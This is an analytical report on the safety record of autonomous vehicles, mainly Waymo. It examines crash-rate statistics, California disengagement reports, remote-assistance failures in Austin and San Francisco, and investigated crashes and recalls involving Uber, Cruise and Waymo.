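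Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different manufacturers' systems. Combining data is reasonable for judging the technology as a whole, but it can hide a bad release. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled over its latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 per cent. For new releases, Waymo relies on its testing and safety case, and the fleet record can confirm their safety only much later.

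### Why the record can't credit the rules

The same crash record is possible whether the rules in Waymo's validation layer are essential or nearly useless. Suppose the learned planner alone would have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the validation layer prevents 90 per cent of them. The fleet then has 0.67 per million miles. If the planner alone would have only 0.70, the fleet would have the same rate with a layer that prevents about 4 per cent.

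The crash rate also depends on much more than these two components. Lidar may detect a pedestrian whom a camera would miss, and a detailed map may show a junction before the car's sensors can detect it. Waymo chooses which roads to serve, remote staff respond to the cars' requests for help, and mechanics maintain the cars. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviews 45 crashes. The one most clearly attributable to Waymo happened because a front wheel came off, which no rule about trajectories could have prevented.

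Waymo itself credits several of these layers. It puts multiple sensor types first among its ten lessons and says cameras "aren't enough". On its safety data page, it says remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely. It doesn't estimate on either page how much any one layer contributes.

The crash types are only weak evidence about whether hand-coded rules or learned driving reduced crashes. Human drivers often crash at intersections because they run a light or misjudge a gap, and hard limits on red lights and collisions should prevent many such crashes. But a planner trained on careful driving would also stop at red lights, and it would avoid crashes caused by drinking or phone use. Either the rules or the training could explain why single-vehicle crashes nearly disappeared.

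Waymo could better estimate how much the validation layer improves safety without removing the rules from any car. It could publish how often the layer rejects a plan, then simulate what would have happened if the car had followed the rejected plans. The results would depend on how realistic the simulation was, but they would be much better evidence about the layer than the fleet's crash rate.

### Comparing Waymo with Cruise and Tesla

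Comparing crash rates between companies can be misleading. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo with Cruise, GM's former robotaxi company, in San Francisco. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million driverless miles, while Cruise had about 59 in its pilot and 64 in its later commercial service. Cruise's rate was about four times as high even though both companies used lidar, detailed maps and remote staff. Since such similar fleets can differ this much, a gap between two very different fleets can't simply be attributed to rules.

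Comparing Waymo's crash record with Tesla's wouldn't isolate the effect of hand-written rules. Tesla relies more on end-to-end learning and hasn't said whether any hand-written checks remain, but its cars also depend mainly on cameras, while Waymo's add lidar and radar. If Tesla's cars hit more pedestrians at night, the cause could be a missing rule, a missing sensor or a less capable network.

Crash records also differ in whether a person was supervising the car. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car and could stop it. The crash record from such rides reflects both the software and the employee, so a good employee can make poor software look safe. Privately owned Teslas using Full Self-Driving also need an attentive driver, so their crash figures have the same problem.

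Crash counts also can't show how safe a fleet is without its mileage. Ten crashes would be a terrible result over 100,000 miles but an excellent one over 100 million. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Even with mileage, a fair comparison between fleets would have to adjust for the streets each one drove on, as Waymo does when it compares its cars with human drivers.

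Waymo (2025) notes that new federal rules changed which crashes must be reported after 16 June 2025, days before Tesla's robotaxi launch. The old rules covered more minor incidents, so a count of all crashes would favour Tesla over Waymo's earlier record. Counts of injury crashes should be less affected. In 2025 Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential, and IIHS needed such descriptions to judge which crashes a person would have reported.

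Federal investigations of Tesla's driver-supervised system don't provide a crash rate for robotaxis. NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Teslas had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. The red-light reports also don't show whether a hand-written rule would have helped, because they leave open whether Tesla's software failed to detect the signals or detected them and drove on.

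## What do disengagement reports and calls for remote help show?

People step in to help self-driving cars far more often than the cars crash, so these interventions could reveal problems that crash rates miss. California has published counts of disengagements, in which a test car switches from automated to human control. The counts are a poor measure of safety, but the reported causes of disengagements provide some useful evidence about monitors. Driverless cars request help from remote staff instead, and companies don't publish how often this happens. The best evidence on remote help comes from two incidents: in one, a remote agent gave a wrong answer, and in the other, too many cars requested help at once.

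### What California made companies report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Each year they reported their test miles and, for every disengagement, who initiated it, the type of road and the cause in plain language.

The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The advocacy group behind Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* took these company figures from the state's data:

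| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox averaged three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because even with only 20 disengagements, Zoox's underlying average is probably at least 39,000 miles. However, the gap may have nothing to do with safety.

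### Why miles per disengagement is a poor measure

Suppose a test car meets ten awkward situations in 100,000 miles, and one of them would end in a crash if nobody took over. A cautious safety driver who takes over in all ten records 10,000 miles per disengagement. With the same software, a more relaxed driver who takes over in only two records a better figure of 50,000, but the car crashes if the dangerous situation is not one of those two.

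Companies also decide which takeovers to report. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) note in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* that Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover and leaves out cases where the outcome would have been harmless. In the example above, a perfect simulation would leave one disengagement in 100,000 miles. This is a reasonable way to exclude needless takeovers, but the reported rate then depends on the simulation and can't be fairly compared with that of a company that reports every takeover.

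The choice of roads matters too. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software could explain the drop, but so could busier streets or stricter instructions to safety drivers.

The measure also covers less of the driving as the technology matures, because a driverless car has no safety driver to take over. Driverless test miles rose from 552,895 in the previous year (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025) to 4.192 million (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The three companies' miles in the table add up to roughly the rest of the statewide total, so the table probably covers only cars with a safety driver. Commercial service was exempt from disengagement reports, which left out most of Waymo's driving. California DMV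 says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### What the stated causes reveal

Khan and colleagues, at the US Department of Transportation, sorted the causes given in 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. Wrong predictions of what other road users would do were the most common cause, at 24 per cent, followed by planning at 21 per cent. Perception errors and system problems, such as hardware and software faults, each made up 17 per cent.

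This ranking is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because Apple, which was then testing cars in California, filed 62 per cent of all the reports and nearly all of those that listed prediction as the cause. In 2023, about half of Waymo's reports cited control problems, while 95 per cent of those from Motional, another developer, cited system problems. The 14,778 reports also contained only 542 different descriptions, so companies mostly reused stock phrases.

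Human drivers ended the automated driving in 86 per cent of cases, and the system itself did so in 14 per cent. Companies told their drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, so the 86 per cent is not the share of dangers that the monitors missed. The reports don't record which takeovers prevented a crash or whether the system had already raised an alarm, and researchers would need both to estimate how many hazards a monitor missed.

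Khan and colleagues review an earlier study of more than 2,500 reports from 2021. In 69 per cent of them, the system apparently worked as designed but wasn't good enough, for example because it missed an object or chose an unsafe path. Only 14 per cent clearly involved a fault, such as broken hardware. A monitor that checks whether the sensors and computers are working could detect many of these faults but would miss most cases where the system wasn't good enough. Half of those cases involved how the car perceived its surroundings, and a rule layer may depend on the same perception.

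A handover can also cause a crash by itself. In October 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators found that a diagnostic check could treat a harmless rounding error as a sign that the car had lost track of its location. The false alarm switched off the only thing driving the car, when a safe stop would have been a much better fallback.

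### What California collects now

California ended disengagement reporting on 28 April 2026. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had lobbied against expanding the reports, but the department's criticism of them is fair. These are the main replacements, besides crash and mileage reports:

| Report | What counts | Who files it |
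|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Companies testing with a safety driver, and those selling systems that need a person ready to take over |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slowing by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Companies testing cars, with or without a driver |
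| Immobilization | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves or drives it | Companies running driverless cars, including commercial services |

The braking reports could provide some of the missing evidence on false alarms, because companies must state what kind of object triggered the braking. But they don't have to explain the cause of each event, so a report may not show whether the object was really there. The speed limit also excludes many city streets, and the rule exempts commercial robotaxis.

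The system-failure reports leave out precautionary takeovers, but they may also leave out important ones. If a safety driver brakes because a fully working system failed to detect a cyclist, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Such shortcomings accounted for most of the 2021 disengagements.

The immobilization reports fill a gap, because California previously learned of stuck cars mainly from social media and the news. Companies must now record how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But a car that waits ten minutes in traffic for a remote agent's answer and then drives on doesn't count as immobilized. None of the reports listed in the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) includes a count of questions to remote staff.

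### The wrong answer in Austin

Asking a person for confirmation went wrong in Austin on 12 January 2026, about a month after Waymo issued a software recall over school buses. A guardrail on an LLM agent may also ask a person for confirmation.

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road had two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median, so traffic both ways had to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and dry.

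An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, according to the NTSB. Three other cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none crashed.

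The Waymo was already stopped, as the law required, so asking a person could only make the outcome worse. The car would presumably have stayed stopped if that person had answered correctly or not at all.

The question also combined two conditions, so an agent could answer "No" after failing to recognise the bus or failing to see the lights. Separate questions might have produced a better answer, or at least shown what the agent got wrong.

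The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates what investigators have concluded. The agent's answer was clearly wrong, but the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't cover what the agent could see, how long the agent looked or what Waymo's software had already detected.

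All seven companies in a 2026 Senate inquiry said their systems would ignore dangerous guidance, and Waymo said its system can reject suggestions. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on that inquiry, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these claims. The protection may well work when a remote agent suggests a path through a parked car, because the car's sensors can detect the obstacle. It works much less well when the car requests help with something its own software can't determine. To reject the agent's "No" in Austin, the software would have needed to know that the signals were active, which was the very thing it had requested help with.

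Waymo could require two remote agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but both agents would probably look at the same images, so glare that misled one could easily mislead the other. A second check would also take more staff time, which was in short supply in San Francisco three weeks earlier.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm, a precaution left over from the early days of the service.

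Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). However, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in groups.

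Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for each individual car, since requesting confirmation at one strange intersection is sensible. But the power cut put hundreds of cars in that situation at once, and a company that plans its staffing around an average day will be unprepared for a common-cause problem like this.

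The number of crossings alone doesn't explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings average about 10 a minute over 12 hours. Waymo later said it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time. If it had that many in December, each agent would have received about one question every seven minutes, even if every crossing had prompted one.

The peaks were probably much higher, and each request may have taken longer than usual in heavy traffic. Suppose 30 requests arrive each minute and each takes an agent three minutes. Seventy agents can then handle about 23 a minute, so the queue grows by nearly 7 every minute. After half an hour, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait almost nine minutes. Each stopped car makes the traffic worse, which can lead to more requests.

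Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggests other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, including poor systems for sorting and assigning requests and cars rejecting everything the agents recommended. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first. Lost connections could also have contributed, since the power cut knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its account, Waymo mentions only the spike in requests and the delays.

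Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for advice has reached a safe fallback. In Smith's view, a car that can't get out of the way without a person's help arguably shouldn't be classified as able to handle its own fallback.

Waymo's main technical fix was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars should then ask fewer questions, which should reduce the backlog. But this also means less human checking at intersections where Waymo once thought checking was worthwhile. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if the cars handle dark signals well, but Waymo didn't publish how often human agents had corrected the cars.

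### How well can a person act as the safeguard?

That missing number matters for judging remote assistance in general. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say.

Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that roughly 70 remote agents oversee about 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 each. If all the cars were on the road and every agent were constantly busy, each car would get an average of 84 seconds of attention an hour. That is too little for people to be steering the fleet remotely, but a few seconds of advice can still decide whether a car passes a school bus.

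Nobody outside the companies can calculate how accurate the remote agents are. The Austin case shows that they make serious mistakes, but not how often. Even a low error rate could matter in a fleet this large. If each of 3,000 cars sent one question a day and agents were right 99 per cent of the time, they would still give 30 wrong answers a day.

The Senate report emphasises that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. It is reasonable to require agents to know American traffic law, but overseas staffing can't explain the Austin mistake, because that agent was in Michigan.

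Another concern in the report is latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote agent. Waymo gave averages of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas, while May Mobility's worst case was 500. Delays this long could be dangerous if someone were steering remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles per hour, but they hardly matter when the car is stopped and the agent only has to answer yes or no. The time an agent takes to become free, look at the scene and decide is likely to be much longer, and the report gives no figures for it.

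That wait can cause problems even without a crash. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. California now requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. The rule should help police reach a company, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for advice.

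Human confirmation seems most useful for occasional, unrelated problems when the car can wait somewhere safe and a person can interpret something the software can't. It is a weak safeguard when a hazard develops within seconds or when one event confuses many cars at once. It can also weaken a rule that is already keeping the car stopped, unless the system requires stronger evidence to drive on than to stay stopped.

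## What happens when a rule acts on wrong or missing information?

A rule layer can work as its engineers intended and still fail to prevent a crash, or add to the injuries, if the software gives it a wrong description of the scene. Investigators' reports and recall filings describe several such cases in enough detail to trace them from the sensors to the brakes. In most of them, the sensors detected the person or object, and the mistakes came later, in identifying it, locating it or predicting its path, and in how engineers had programmed the car to respond.

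### Tempe: a one-second wait before braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph with a safety driver on board. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's changing view of her:

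| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
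| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it erased the record of where she had been and, without that record, treated her as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software also assumed that she would move as things of that class usually do, and a vehicle or bicycle in a lane usually travels along it. Neither prediction had her walking across the road.

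Until 1.2 seconds before impact, a rule against hitting people had nothing to act on. Yet at 3.9 seconds the car was still 74 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's own braking limits. Those limits were 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for how quickly the deceleration could build up.

When the software finally recognised the danger, another rule delayed the response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which only braking beyond those limits could prevent a crash. In an emergency, the system waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took over first. Uber told investigators it had added this wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The system didn't alert the driver when the wait began.

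After the wait, the car would brake to its permitted limit only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. In an emergency, braking to that limit was already not enough, so waiting another second would usually make hard braking even less likely. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the wait before braking would have had a limited effect on its own, because Uber also restricted how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the wait began. Without either restriction, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. With the build-up limit still in place, the car would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, unless braking had delayed it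 long enough for her to get clear.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, with a separate radar and camera, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but even a much less reliable system would have been valuable.

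The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made that braking available during automated driving, so the conflict between the two systems was evidently solvable. Uber also changed its own software to keep an object's tracking record when the object was reclassified, and to allow hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. A company's replay of a crash it has already studied is weak evidence about the next crash, but it suggests that the original sensor data was good enough for earlier braking.

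### San Francisco: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

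The most detailed account is a report by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the woman either. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the same data to argue that the robotaxi should have been more careful much earlier. Its learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way in time, so the car gained 8 mph while she was crossing its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when someone is in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths that could lead the woman and the Nissan to collide, but its planner considered only collisions with the robotaxi.

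What happened after the impact is less open to dispute. The collision detection system correctly detected that the car had hit something. It used the latest tracking data to locate the impact on the car, but the woman was so low and close that the lidar had picked up only her raised leg. The system placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision of this kind. For a side collision, it ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

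Cruise's collision rules treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it made no difference that the software kept losing its classification of the woman. But the engineers hadn't allowed for an error about her position, and an ordinary trajectory check wouldn't have corrected it because the road ahead of the car was clear.

The car stopped only because her body was obstructing a wheel, so its wheel speeds no longer matched and triggered a monitor meant to detect malfunctions. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Wheel speeds don't depend on cameras, lidar or a map, so the monitor could detect that something was wrong when the tracking software couldn't. But it triggered about four seconds after the pull-over began, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

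Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. Waiting can block a lane, and he suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's design. But after a car hits a person, moving could do far more harm than a short delay, so staying put seems the better default unless the car itself is in immediate danger.

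Cruise told regulators in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that new software would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered 950 vehicles. It didn't address how the cars approached pedestrians, which was why federal regulators had opened their investigation. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the case after the recall because Cruise had stopped operating.

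Braking as a fallback can also cause harm. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns cars that could brake unexpectedly, either because road users close behind made the sensors less precise or because the software responded to a supposed risk ahead. The unexpected braking raised the chance of a rear-end crash.

### A pickup, a pole and a series of gates

Waymo's recalls from February 2024 to May 2025 involved no injuries, but they show other ways a car can misjudge an obstacle. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and updates its own fleet.

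In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. The software mispredicted the pickup's movement, and the car hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) calls the arrangement exceptionally rare, which is probably true, but when every car runs the same software, one rare object can cause the same crash repeatedly. A second human driver might well have judged the pickup correctly. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* records an earlier, similar problem with articulated vehicles.

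A check that compares the car's plan with predicted positions doesn't help when the prediction is wrong. A rule that also required a minimum distance from the pickup's measured position might have helped, because both cars approached the pickup from behind at low relative speed.

In May 2024, another Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash:

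- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

So the car had detected the pole but badly underestimated how much hitting it would matter. Waymo doesn't explain the purpose of the score, though it presumably lets a car drive over leaves or a plastic bag without braking. The map could have prevented the crash even with the wrong score, but it was missing the edge. Waymo corrected the software and the map in all 672 vehicles.

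The third recall covered 1,212 vehicles and followed at least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers over two years. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the objects or how it responded to them. Better perception would fix a detection fault but might not help with a response fault. Waymo says its new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but doesn't claim to have eliminated them.

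None of the three filings states whether the faulty component was learned or hand-coded. They also don't mention the validation layer that Waymo described in December 2025, so it's unclear whether that layer existed at the time and approved these plans.

### Santa Monica: a child hidden behind an SUV

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo was driving past a queue of stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and ran across the road from in front of it, hidden by a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

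Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. If so, perception and braking both worked well. A trajectory check couldn't have rejected the plan earlier, because the plan was legal and the lane was clear until she appeared.

Waymo adds that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison is fair about reaction times but leaves out the choice of speed. An attentive driver who saw children and a line of cars outside a school might already have been going slower than 17 mph.

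A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car braking equally hard from 15 mph at the same point would have stopped before reaching her. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit.

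A rule to slow down near schools would have needed very little from perception, because the map showed the school and the clock showed that it was drop-off time. The Waymo had also just let out a passenger in front of the school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given those conditions.

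The rule would have to cover the whole area, not only the official crossings. Police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The delay would be small, since driving 200 metres at 15 mph instead of 25 takes 12 seconds longer. A more general rule could limit speed wherever parked or queuing vehicles might hide a pedestrian, but it would apply to a large share of city streets, so the delays would add up.

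After the collision, the Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. This was roughly what Koopman had recommended after the Cruise crash.

### Which crashes could another check have prevented?

Bad data alone doesn't explain all of these cases. The towed pickup may have involved a sound rule acting on bad data. In Tempe, bad data was only part of the problem, because the braking rule made the software wait even after it had placed the woman in the car's path. Bad data doesn't explain Santa Monica at all, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software got anything wrong about what it could see.

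The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the accounts above. Only the Tempe account includes a simulation of a separate system, Volvo's own emergency braking.

| Case | What the software got wrong | Design choice that contributed | Would a separate sensor check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The woman's type and path | Erased tracking record, delayed braking, Volvo's system switched off | Probably |
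| San Francisco, after impact | Where the woman was | Moving without waiting for remote staff | Only if it could detect someone under the car |
| Towed pickup | Its future movement | Not stated | Probably, if it used measured distance |
| Utility pole | How much damage it could do | Not stated | Probably |
| Gates and chains | Not stated | Not stated | Probably for gates, less so for thin chains |
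| Santa Monica | Nothing known | Perhaps the speed near a school | No |

The case for an independent check is strongest when the main software detects an object but misinterprets it. A simple lidar check like Perception Simplex's can work without distinguishing a bicycle from a pedestrian or predicting how a towed pickup steers. But it would also stop the car for some harmless objects, which is presumably why Waymo scores objects for damage. It might not reliably detect something as thin as a chain. A car can also detect a hazard correctly and still respond too weakly, as in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which concerns cars that might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

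These cases can't show how often such checks succeed. Investigators write reports about crashes and companies file recalls for defects, but a rule that prevents a collision leaves no public record. Even the Cruise car braked before it hit the woman, because its software had detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it had not identified a person there.

The design choices are easier to learn from, because engineers could have questioned most of them before anyone was hurt. Several concerned what the software should assume when information was missing. Uber's software treated an object with no tracking record as stationary. Cruise's collision system classified the collision as a side impact without a reliable position for the woman. Waymo's map had no hard edge to keep the car away from the pole, and in Santa Monica a Waymo car drove past the queue at a speed that was safe only if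 nobody stepped out. Jackson and colleagues' certified control instead treats a gap in the lidar evidence as a possible obstacle. A car built that way would have to slow down or stop much more often, so engineers would still need to decide which gaps are dangerous enough to justify slowing or stopping.

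## What happens when rules conflict, and do the repairs last?

A car with accurate information and sensible rules can still do the wrong thing if two of its rules require opposite actions and the software gives priority to the wrong one. Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 include one clear case of this, at stopped school buses, and one possible case, at closed freeway lanes. In both cases, more incidents followed the software repair. Taking the cars off freeways kept them out of closed freeway lanes but also reduced the service.

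In its filings, Waymo refers to "features" and to what the software prioritises, but does not specify which parts engineers wrote by hand. Treating any of these features as a hand-coded rule is an inference.

### How a courtesy overrode the school-bus law

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This normally helps, for example when a car is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how this feature conflicted with stopping for school buses. While a car was yielding to a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its arm.

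The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, which appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify its own car as blocking a priority vehicle when the car was at a stopped school bus.

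Waymo doesn't describe how the software weighed the two demands, but a simple scoring scheme shows how a new predictor could reverse the outcome even if the penalties stay the same. Suppose passing the bus carries a penalty of 100, and blocking a priority vehicle carries a penalty of 150 multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking one. If the old predictor puts that probability at 10 per cent, the penalty for staying put is 15 and the car waits. If the new one puts it at 80 per cent, the penalty for staying put is 120 and the car passes the bus.

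Testing the two features separately might not have revealed the mistake, which was in how they ranked against each other. It apparently did no harm until the predictions changed. Waymo describes prediction as part of its learned driving model, so a learned component may well have triggered a badly ranked hand-written rule, but the filing doesn't confirm that the predictor was learned or the rule hand-written.

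A strict ranking that always put stopping for the bus first would have prevented this particular failure, because no prediction about blocked traffic could have outweighed the stop arm. The ranking would create some awkward cases, such as an ambulance stuck behind the waiting car, and it would still depend on recognising the bus.

The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before the arm had folded. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, the last from 14 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December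 and covered 3,067 vehicles.

The hotfix changed the ranking so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus. It included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, which Waymo didn't describe.

### School-bus incidents after the hotfix

CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the cars involved in November may not have received the hotfix yet, but all of the cars had it by December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of the 19 Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

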